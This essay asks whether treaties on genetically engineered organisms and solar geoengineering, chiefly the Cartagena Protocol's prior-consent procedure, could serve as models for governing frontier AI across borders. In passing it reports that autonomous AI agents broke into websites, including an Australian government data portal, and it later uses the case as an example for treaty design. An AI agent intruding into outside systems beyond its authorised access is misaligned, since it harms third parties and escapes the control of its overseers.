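# Biotechnology and Solar Geoengineering Law as Models for Governing Frontier AI

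## Three technologies and the rules they now have

Genetic engineering, solar geoengineering and frontier artificial intelligence all interest international lawyers because a few people in one country can develop them, and the effects may reach people in many others. Genetic engineering changes an organism's hereditary material directly. Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification (SRM), would deliberately cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them.

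States have negotiated over genetic engineering since the early 1990s, chiefly under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), and took up geoengineering in the same forum around 2010. The first treaty devoted to AI opened for signature in September 2024. People who want international rules for AI have therefore looked to the two older fields for models, but they disagree about what to borrow. Much of the disagreement is about whether particular legal devices, such as a duty to obtain another country's consent before exporting an engineered organism there, would still work when applied to software.

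### Engineered organisms and gene drives

Biotechnology law uses the term "living modified organisms" (LMOs) for the living products of genetic engineering. The term comes from the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on the movement of such organisms between countries. It covers any living organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. "Modern biotechnology" includes laboratory methods that work directly on DNA or RNA and the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, but not conventional breeding. "Living" means able to pass on or copy genetic material, so seeds and viruses count, and the protocol expressly adds sterile organisms. The definition covers a modified soybean but not the oil made from it.

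Seed companies such as Bayer and Corteva develop many of the genetically modified crops on the market, and farmers plant roughly 200 million hectares of them a year. The underlying skills have spread well beyond the seed industry. Since 2012 the CRISPR technique, in which a guide molecule steers a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, has put gene editing within reach of an ordinary university laboratory.

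LMOs cross borders as cargo, pollen and spilled seed. In 2001 the biologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in *Nature* that they had found engineered DNA in traditional maize in the Mexican state of Oaxaca, although Mexico had suspended the planting of modified maize in 1998. The most obvious possible source was imported American grain. Critics attacked the methods, and the journal's editor concluded the following year that the evidence had not been strong enough to publish. The case shows how hard it can be to establish even that a gene has spread. The damage may also be purely commercial. In 2006 traces of an unapproved Bayer rice turned up in the American long-grain supply. American regulators saw no danger to health, but Japan and the European Union restricted imports, and Bayer later agreed to pay American growers up to $750 million.

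A gene drive is a genetic change built to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. An animal with one copy of a gene normally passes it to about half of its offspring. In a common laboratory design, researchers insert genes for the CRISPR enzyme and its guide into one chromosome. In the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the partner chromosome at the matching spot, and the cell repairs the break by copying the inserted genes from the first chromosome. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

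The effect compounds quickly. Let *q* be the fraction of gene copies at the target site, across the population, that carry the drive, and let *c* be the fraction of cases in which the copying succeeds. If the animals mate at random and the drive does not weaken them, the drive's share in the next generation is *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*). For an ordinary gene, *c* is zero and the share stays the same. If *c* is one, the share of copies without the drive is squared every generation (0.99, then 0.98, then 0.96), and a drive that starts at 1% passes 99% in nine generations. For many mosquitoes, that is less than a year. Real drives spread less effectively than the formula predicts because carriers are often less healthy, mutations at the target site block the enzyme, and wild populations do not mix freely.

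In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London described a gene drive for *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that is a main carrier of malaria in Africa. The drive disrupts a gene that females need to develop and reproduce. It reached every mosquito in the test cages within 7 to 11 generations, and egg production fell until the caged populations collapsed. As of 2025 nobody had reported releasing an engineered drive into the wild, and only a few groups have the insect-rearing facilities and the money to try. But a country that released a self-sustaining drive would in practice be deciding for the neighbours that share its mosquitoes, and no one has field-tested a way to stop or reverse a drive after release.

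### Reflecting sunlight

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide or another substance to an altitude of about 20 kilometres, where it would form a haze of tiny reflective particles. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 had a similar effect. It put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the Earth's average surface temperature fell by roughly half a degree Celsius over the following year or so. The particles drop out within a year or two, so maintaining the cooling would require continuous flights. The injections would not reduce the carbon dioxide that causes the warming.

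Existing airliners cannot carry useful loads that high in the tropics, but Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a purpose-built fleet would cost about $2.25 billion a year on average over the first fifteen years of a modest programme. Dozens of governments could afford that, which explains why so much writing on the subject focuses on the risk of one state acting alone. The American start-up Make Sunsets has been launching balloons carrying sulphur dioxide since 2022, but in amounts far too small to affect the climate.

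A deployment would change the weather everywhere, but the effects would differ by region. Jim Haywood and colleagues showed with climate models in 2013 that particles confined to the northern hemisphere would cause drought in the Sahel, while particles confined to the southern hemisphere would make the region wetter. Sulphate particles also deplete ozone. If a state cooled the planet substantially for decades and then stopped abruptly, most of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two, too fast for farmers or ecosystems to adjust. A government whose harvest failed during a deployment would have difficulty proving that the deployment was the cause, because harvests also fail for other reasons.

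### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers called parameters or "weights". Developers adjust these numbers by training the network on vast amounts of text, images and computer code, and then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. With access to a browser or a computer's command line, the model can work as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

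Training a frontier model from scratch requires data centres full of specialised chips, which only a small group of companies, most of them in the United States and China, can assemble. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. After training, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone with suitable hardware can copy, modify and run the open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

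Harm from a model can cross a border over the internet in seconds. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the risks on the agenda between Washington and Beijing range from attacks on infrastructure to people using AI to help build biological weapons. They also include agents that escape control, and one such case has already crossed a border. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times also reports a concern raised by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either power would assure the other that an intrusion into sensitive infrastructure by one of its agents was not a deliberate attack. Even a minor intrusion might provoke a serious response. Biotechnology and geoengineering pose no quite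 comparable risk, because engineered maize and sulphur dioxide do not look like the start of a military operation.

### The forms that international rules take

International law has no legislature, and most of its rules depend on consent. A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that international law makes binding only on the states that accept it. Acceptance usually takes two steps. A government first signs, which announces its intention to join and obliges it in the meantime not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It then commits to becoming a party by ratifying, typically after its parliament has approved. Even a state that has ratified is not bound by the treaty's main provisions until the treaty enters into force, which for most multilateral treaties requires a set number of ratifications. A state can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The United States signed the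 CBD in 1993 and has never ratified it, while nearly every other state has.

A protocol is a separate treaty that builds on an earlier one and must be ratified separately. When negotiators cannot settle the hard obligations at once, they often agree on a framework convention with general aims and a standing forum, and leave the details to protocols. The Cartagena Protocol grew out of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in this way. Only parties to the CBD may join the protocol, so the United States, a leading exporter of modified crops, cannot join because it is not a party to the CBD.

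The standing forum is usually a conference of the parties (COP), where the treaty's members meet every year or two. COP decisions guide how members apply the treaty but usually do not bind them in themselves. CBD decision X/33 of 2010, which asked governments to hold back from most climate-related geoengineering, is a non-binding decision of this kind. However, courts can use a COP decision to interpret a treaty provision when it expresses the parties' shared understanding of what the provision means.

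A rule of customary international law needs no written text. It arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. It then binds every state, including those that did not join the relevant treaties, with a narrow exception for a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. The customary rule most obviously relevant to all three technologies is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures to stop activities under its control from seriously harming others. A state that took reasonable care has not broken this rule, even if serious harm follows.

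Soft law consists of codes, principles and declarations that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Governments, scientists and companies all write it. For AI, it includes leading developers' own published safety frameworks and the voluntary White House Accord that American technology companies signed in September 2026. Agreeing on soft law takes weeks or months, rather than the years a treaty takes, but signatories can abandon it just as quickly.

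### International rules on AI at the end of 2026

The only treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention defines an "artificial intelligence system" as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition includes a program that ranks welfare claims as well as a frontier model, and the convention has no separate category for the most capable models. It covers activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law at every stage of a system's life.

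Article 3, which sets the convention's scope, matters most for frontier AI. Governments must apply the convention to their own public authorities and to private actors working on the authorities' behalf. For other private activity, including nearly all work at frontier developers, a state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". It must announce its choice in a declaration, which it may later amend. The Dutch government's Treaty Database record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists three such declarations. Norway chose direct application, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU undertook to apply the obligations to private actors through its own AI Act. Two states could therefore comply fully even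 if one regulated its AI companies closely and the other did rather little.

Article 3 also excludes whole fields of activity. The convention does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion is important for frontier AI because a developer may train, test and internally use a model for months before any customer sees it. If an agent broke into outsiders' computers during a test, the convention might apply to that test, but someone would first have to show a potential interference with rights or democratic institutions. Damage to property or to another state's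 security might not be enough.

Within that scope the obligations are general. Each party must maintain measures for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, including testing before first use where appropriate. Each must also assess whether certain uses call for "a moratorium or ban", but only uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. No party needs another's permission for anything. A conference of the parties will discuss implementation, issue recommendations and receive reports from each party, the first due within two years of joining. The preamble describes the convention as a framework that later instruments may supplement, so the parties could conceivably add a protocol on frontier models, as the CBD's parties did with the Cartagena Protocol.

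None of this is in force yet. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026, by the Council of Europe's count (2026). In late October, Treaty Database still listed only one ratification, which the EU had deposited on 15 May. The convention enters into force a little over three months after the fifth ratification, provided at least three are from member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. If all four came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027 at the earliest. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China.

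The EU's declaration points to the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that does place binding obligations on frontier developers. As a regulation, it applies directly throughout the EU without national legislation. It is regional law rather than a treaty open to countries worldwide, but it applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to document them and give information to the businesses that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act identifies partly through a compute threshold, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents.

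The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers are stronger than any that an international body holds over AI, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Act will also mostly not apply to models that a company outside Europe trains and uses only in-house, or to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

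The United Nations has created institutions for AI but no obligations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others compare approaches. Both bodies cover only non-military AI. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel cannot require states or companies to do anything, but it can give states a common account of the risks, which treaty negotiations on other subjects have depended on.

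The United States and China have meanwhile opened their own channel. In May 2026, around President Trump's state visit to Beijing, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. They held the first session in September during a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who run those trade talks, led the delegations, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way").

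Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed two arrangements. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes them as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), closely matches China's list but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". Trump prefers that term, and the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use it, but it does not appear in Xinhua's list.

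Both documents are summaries of a meeting, and neither sets out duties. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant use of the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. These questions were still open in November, when the investor Stephen Wu asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether the eventual text would define an incident ("a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?") and who would staff each end of the channel. Without a definition, the channel may still be useful in a crisis because officials would know whom to call, but it gives neither government grounds to complain if the other stays silent.

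The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would be the talks' most substantive commitment, and it would apply to military uses, which the European and UN instruments all exclude. Its legal standing is weak. No written statement from the meeting included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to make sure that AI "always remains under human control", which is broader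 and contains no specific commitment. Spoken undertakings can bind states; in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to its foreign minister's oral assurance about Greenland. The case for a binding commitment is much weaker here, because a finance minister was paraphrasing the agreement on television and the other side made no matching statement.

UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November, and Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. VOA reported that Trump used the meeting to reject "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters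 that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Proposals for going further differ in what they take from the older fields. Some people want a treaty that would require prior approval for the most dangerous AI activities, adapting the consent procedure that importing states have for living modified organisms. Others want a prohibition, or a moratorium that would last until developers met stated conditions, and cite the resistance to geoengineering as precedent. A third group would rely on scientific norms and self-regulation, as genetic engineers did in the 1970s before governments stepped in. A fourth rejects both fields as models, because they think the record is poor or the technologies are too unlike AI. These groups disagree about whether a rule can define the activity and inspectors can detect it, whether states and companies have any reason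 to hold back, whether general international law already obliges them to, and whether treaties can keep pace with AI and bring in the states that lead it.

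## The case for a prior-approval treaty

The argument for approval in advance is strongest where nobody can undo the harm. A court can order a polluter to pay for cleaning up an oil spill, but it cannot recall a gene drive from a mosquito population, or an open-weight model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. If the people exposed to such a product are to have any say, they need it before the product reaches them. Yet no treaty in force gives a country even the right to see the safety tests of a foreign model that its citizens will use. If a government requires tests on its own, developers may also move their work abroad, which is the main reason for putting the testing requirement in a treaty as well as in national law.

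### The proposals of Wilson and Baum

*Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), by Grant Wilson, proposes a single binding treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson, a lawyer then working with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, thought that bioengineering already posed a risk of global catastrophe and that nanotechnology and AI would do so later. His treaty would have seven elements: a mandatory form of the precautionary principle, a body of experts with regulatory powers, courts equipped to review scientific risks, public participation, binding rules for scientists, laboratory safeguards, and oversight of sensitive publications.

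If the experts found that the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded the acceptable level, they could require every party to regulate the technology, or to prohibit it until researchers knew more. A developer who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern. Where nobody could estimate the probability of disaster, the experts could still order precautions against the worst case, provided these cost little. Wilson's example for AI is a duty to build an approved failsafe into any superintelligent system with control over weapons. The experts could also require permits. Laboratories above a certain level of danger would have to register, announce regulated work in advance and open their records to international inspectors. The parties could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote.

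Under this plan, dangerous work needs approval wherever it takes place, whether or not anything crosses a border. Wilson argues that an accident in one country could harm all the others, so rules that cover only some countries leave a gap. He gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to take his human cloning project to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

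Wilson's *Emerging Technologies* (2012), a shorter essay, had also covered geoengineering. In its proposal, the expert body would monitor national laws on matters such as laboratory safety, geoengineering tests and the sale of DNA synthesisers, and countries that failed to comply would face significant penalties. Wilson and Baum (2013) discussed the same four technologies in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* but wrote little about the treaty's contents. They asked who could negotiate it and found existing organisations a poor fit. The World Health Organization, for example, had concluded only one treaty, on tobacco, and neither AI nor geoengineering falls within its public health mandate. They leaned towards a new body that would first study the technologies and later draft a treaty.

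The weakness of these plans is how much power governments would have to give up. A panel could issue binding orders about some of their most valuable industries, and a government could overrule it only by assembling a majority of other governments. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which proposed an international organisation for AI alone, faced the same problem. It concluded that a body with binding legislative and enforcement powers would regulate best, but that states would probably resist delegating decisions about AI weapons and some kinds of data mining. A consent procedure would require governments to give up less power, because each country decides only what may enter its own territory.

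### The Cartagena procedure

The Cartagena Protocol has been in force since 2003 and now has more than 170 parties. Suppose a company in state A wants to sell modified maize seed for planting in state B, and both states are parties. Before the first shipment, the Protocol requires A to notify B's competent authority in writing or make the company do so. The notification describes the organism, the genetic change, the intended use and the quantity, and includes an existing risk assessment. A must legally require the company to provide accurate information.

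B then has 90 days to acknowledge the notification. Under Article 9 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, B must state whether the notification appears complete and whether it will use its own regulatory framework or the protocol's procedure. If B does not reply, the company may not treat that as consent. Under Article 10, B must also tell the company within the same 90 days whether it has to wait for written consent or may ship without it after at least 90 days.

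If B insists on written consent, it has 270 days from receiving the notification to decide. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or refuse it. It can also extend the deadline by a stated period or ask the company for more information, in which case the time spent waiting for an answer doesn't count toward the 270 days. B must give reasons for anything other than unconditional approval. If B misses the deadline, Article 10(5) again prevents the company from treating silence as consent. This protects an understaffed ministry, but it also lets a government keep a product out for years by not deciding.

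The decision must rest on a risk assessment, which B may require the company to carry out and pay for. Under the method in Annex III, the assessors identify any new characteristics of the organism that could harm biodiversity in the place where it will live, taking human health into account. They estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be, use these estimates to assess the overall risk, and recommend whether it is acceptable or manageable. They work case by case and compare the modified plant with its unmodified parent, so B considers the risks that the modification adds to those of growing ordinary maize.

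Scientific evidence is often inconclusive, so Article 10(6) allows B to refuse or restrict an import to avoid potential harm without scientific certainty about the extent of that harm. The clause permits precaution but doesn't require it, so another country could approve the same seed on the same evidence. Wilson thought this too weak for catastrophic risks. He thought only a duty to act despite uncertainty would protect everyone, because otherwise the most permissive country would set the level of risk for the rest.

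B must post its decision in the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database that also holds summaries of risk assessments, so the next country to receive an application for the same seed can draw on earlier work. B may later change its decision in response to new scientific information.

The consent procedure does not apply to organisms in transit through a country, or to those destined for contained use, such as work in a sealed laboratory that meets the importing country's standards. The largest gap is grain for food, feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade in modified crops. Exporters of such grain do not need prior consent under the protocol. Instead, a country that approves such a crop for domestic use must post the details in the Clearing-House within 15 days, and importing countries may then restrict it under their own laws. The full procedure therefore applies mainly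 to seed and other organisms intended for release into the environment.

Even this limited procedure needs officials in the receiving country. In 2022, almost twenty years after the protocol entered into force, the parties used the Convention on Biological Diversity's *CP-10/2. Compliance* to remind one another that each must designate a national contact point and at least one competent authority. The need for a reminder suggests that some countries would struggle to assess a frontier AI model, which few governments have the staff to test.

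Wilson also judged the protocol too focused on trade to prevent a catastrophe. If a dangerous organism escaped from a laboratory, Article 17 would oblige the government to do little more than notify and consult the countries that might be harmed. He somewhat overstated the point, since Article 2 also obliges each party to ensure that people develop and handle LMOs in a way that prevents or reduces risks. But Article 2 prescribes no particular measures, and the protocol's detailed duties concern the movement of LMOs across borders.

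### Liability for damage

Advance consent does not settle who pays if an organism causes damage, so the parties adopted a separate treaty on this in 2010, the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which entered into force in 2018. It covers significant and measurable harm to biodiversity from LMOs that crossed a border, taking human health into account. The main duties fall on the "operator", any person in direct or indirect control of the organism. Each country specifies in its law who that is, and may include the developer, exporter, importer or carrier, among others.

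An operator must report damage immediately, evaluate it, and take reasonable measures to contain it and restore what was lost. If the operator fails to act, the authorities may do the work and recover the cost. If damage is sufficiently likely without a timely response, the operator must act before it occurs. Someone still has to show that the organism caused the damage under national law, and the Oaxaca maize affair suggests how hard that can be. The negotiators left compensation for private losses to national law, so the treaty would not by itself have helped the American rice growers who lost their export markets in 2006.

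Wilson objected that a duty to clean up comes too late for a catastrophe, and that the preventive duty would rarely apply because catastrophic risks are usually improbable. He is right that cleanup comes too late once disaster strikes, but he neglects deterrence. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful beforehand, although that reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. The Supplementary Protocol allows countries to require insurance or other financial security, which would help with medium-sized accidents but hardly with the largest.

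### The biotech dispute at the World Trade Organization

A right to refuse imports can conflict with trade law. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of modified crops, began the *EC–Biotech* case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the European Communities, the EU's legal name there. European law required approval before anyone could market a modified crop, and approvals had stopped in the late 1990s.

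In September 2006, the panel held that the European Communities had applied a moratorium in practice, without enacting one, from June 1999 to August 2003. It found that this had caused "undue delay", which the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health forbids. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. Six member states had separately banned crops that the European Communities had already approved, and the panel ruled against all nine of these bans because no adequate risk assessment supported them. The agreement lets a government act provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient, but the panel found the evidence sufficient because Europe's scientific committees had already assessed these crops.

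Europe lost because of delay and because it lacked assessments to support the national bans. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe, and it did not condemn the requirement of approval before sale. A government that followed the Cartagena timetable and based each refusal on an Annex III assessment would have been in a much better position. The protocol and WTO law conflict most when a country never answers a notification. That country has not consented under the protocol, but it may well have caused undue delay under WTO law.

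Europe also asked the panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account when interpreting WTO law. The general rules on treaty interpretation require interpreters to consider other international rules that apply "in the relations between the parties". The panel read "the parties" to mean all WTO members. Canada and Argentina had signed the protocol without ratifying it, and the United States had not signed it, so the panel concluded it had no duty to consider the protocol. It accepted that it could consult other treaties to establish the ordinary meaning of words, as it might use a dictionary, but found no need to do so here.

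A study group of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, criticised this reading in 2006 because hardly any treaty has exactly the same membership as the WTO, so the panel's test would exclude nearly all of them. The ruling also does not bind later panels. Still, the case suggests that if the main exporting countries did not join an AI treaty, they could challenge a refusal under trade law, and the refusing country could not count on the treaty as a defence. A model that people use over the internet would fall under different rules, those of the WTO's agreement on services, which has exceptions for public order, human health and essential security interests. Those exceptions might make an AI restriction easier to defend than Europe's crop bans were, but no panel has tested this.

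### A model that crosses a border

Suppose a developer in state A has trained a frontier model and wants people in state B to use it. At first it offers a remote service and keeps the weights on its own servers. A year later it publishes the weights. Suppose also that A and B have joined a treaty that uses the Cartagena procedure with as few changes as possible.

| Cartagena step | Remote service | Open weights |
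|---|---|---|
| Notification before first import | Works if the treaty counts an offer of access as an import | The developer would have to notify every country at once |
| Waiting period | Works; the developer can keep users in B out | Works only if the developer delays publication worldwide |
| Risk assessment | Works, but updates may require a new one | Works once; users can then alter the model |
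| Approval with conditions | Works; the developer can monitor and limit use | Users can ignore the conditions or remove safeguards |
| Refusal | Works in part; some users will disguise their location | Nothing to attach to, unless B can stop publication everywhere |
| Later change of decision | Works; the developer can withdraw access | Nothing to attach to for copies already made |
| Clearing-house | Works | Works |

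The procedure would suit the remote service quite well if the treaty had a different trigger. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the procedure starts when an organism moves from one party to another. Here the model never moves, so the negotiators would have to define an import as offering access to people in B, much as the EU's AI Act applies to models that a company places on the European market. B would then have an identifiable company to deal with, and the company would keep control of the product, which a seed exporter loses as soon as farmers plant the seed. If B discovered a danger after approval, the developer could switch off access in an afternoon, so in this respect the procedure would work better for a hosted model than for maize.

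The developer might still avoid the duty by serving B from a third country outside the treaty. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares such moves to merchants escaping a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The Cartagena Protocol partly addresses this problem by requiring that trade between parties and non-parties be consistent with its objective. An AI treaty could go further and place the duty on the developer's home state, wherever the developer's servers are.

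A more serious weakness is that refusing a model would not protect B from much of the harm. Refusing modified seed closes the main route by which the plant could reach B's fields, though smuggling and pollen from neighbouring countries remain. But if B refuses a model, criminals in A or anywhere else can still use it to attack B's hospitals. A consent requirement would let B protect its people from bad medical advice, fraud or manipulation by a model they use themselves, but it would do little about attacks from abroad, which are among the harms that make people want a treaty on frontier AI.

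With open weights, the difficulty starts earlier, because the protocol assumes an exporter who arranges a shipment to a particular country. A developer who posts a file on a public website arranges no shipment to B, and the only "importer" may be someone in B who downloads it. Copies can reach dozens of countries on the first day. The treaty could require every party's consent before publication, which would give each of them a worldwide veto, or leave the decision to A alone, with no say for B. The only other option is a joint decision by an international body, which would involve the transfer of power that a consent procedure was supposed to avoid.

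Some lesser provisions do carry over. The duty to notify other countries of an unintentional movement would suit a theft or leak of model weights. The liability rules could also carry over, because national law may name a developer as the operator even when someone else holds the organism. The AI treaty would need its own definition of damage, however. Transit poses no problem, since nobody wants to require consent from every country whose cables carry the data.

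The exemption for contained use is a bigger problem. A model that a developer uses only in-house is the nearest equivalent to an organism in a sealed laboratory, and the consent procedure would never begin because the model isn't supplied to customers abroad. But the OpenAI agents entered an Australian government portal even though no one had offered Australia a product. A treaty meant to prevent such incidents has to cover the work inside A before there is anything to import.

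### Certifying countries instead of products

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a scheme that does reach it. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would agree minimum standards with national regulators and then certify countries, rather than companies or models, for adopting and enforcing them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. The scheme is modelled on other industries, such as aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country supervises aviation, and the American regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards.

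To qualify, a country might have to license three things: the development and deployment of models trained with more than a set amount of computation (Trager and colleagues suggest 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as an example), the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Before building a model, a developer would have to tell its national regulator about the training method, data and hardware, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.

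In the example above, the developer would need A's approval before it trained the model, and B would never examine the model. This would close the gaps that border consent leaves, because in-house models would need a licence and A could forbid publication of the weights. If A were lax, it would lose its certificate and its exporters would lose markets, so other countries could put pressure on A without intercepting a file. In return, B would give up the right to decide on each product itself. It could still set stricter rules for its own market, as many countries do for foreign aircraft, but it would have the same trouble enforcing them against open weights.

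*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) described two versions of the trade penalties. In the basic version, countries choose whether to impose them. In the strong version, a country must write them into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) likewise made a commitment to the import ban one of the standards for certification. The strong version addresses a common weakness of treaties, which is that each government would rather leave the burden of punishing violators to others. If the ban is already law everywhere, governments have to organise themselves to avoid enforcing it. Harack also counted it as an advantage that the scheme does not require a treaty, so the nearest AI counterpart to the Cartagena Protocol might not be binding international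 law.

Trager and colleagues support the proposal with the record of similar bodies. Worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Compliance with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The aviation figures are weak evidence on their own, because engines, radar and training also improved over those decades. The money-laundering figures are better evidence that the threat of losing market access changes national laws, but they measure the adoption of rules, not how much laundering those rules prevented.

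Customs officers would have trouble applying the import ban, because a gearbox that engineers designed with an uncertified model looks like any other gearbox. Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody auditing, which the timber trade uses to follow certified wood from forest to shop, and technical methods for marking digital files. They also concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. As AI spreads through ordinary work, a ban on everything made with its help comes close to a general embargo, which governments may hesitate to impose over a regulatory failing. A narrower ban on AI services and on products that contain a model would be easier to enforce but would be a weaker penalty.

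Exporters would probably challenge the ban at the WTO as well. The nearest precedent is fairly encouraging. In the 1990s the United States prohibited imports of shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied this law in an arbitrary and discriminatory way. It accepted a revised version in 2001, after the United States had seriously tried to negotiate and begun to certify countries whose different methods were comparably effective. The IAIO scheme already leaves countries some choice of regulatory method, and it would be easier to defend as fair if an international body issued the certificates.

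Another objection is that inspection spreads dangerous knowledge. To set good standards, the IAIO might need to know how the best models work, and its staff could leak the details or have them stolen. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators would deal with the leading companies and pass on only what the certifiers need. To reduce the remaining risk, they recommend the precautions that the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted for secret intelligence after the discovery of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, such as confidentiality agreements and access for only a few officials. They admit that leading countries will still withhold some information that would improve the standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that some observers want to go further and have international inspectors detect and visit large data centres, which would provide stronger assurance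 but increase the fear of espionage.

The scheme also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues defend this by arguing that private companies lead the field and that arms control would take longer, and they hope civilian rules would serve as a testing ground. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exceptions across its sample and noted that military AI often comes under unpublished rules. But a bank and an army can use the same weights. A government could move a project under direct military authority to escape the licence, and certifiers would struggle to tell whether that was the reason.

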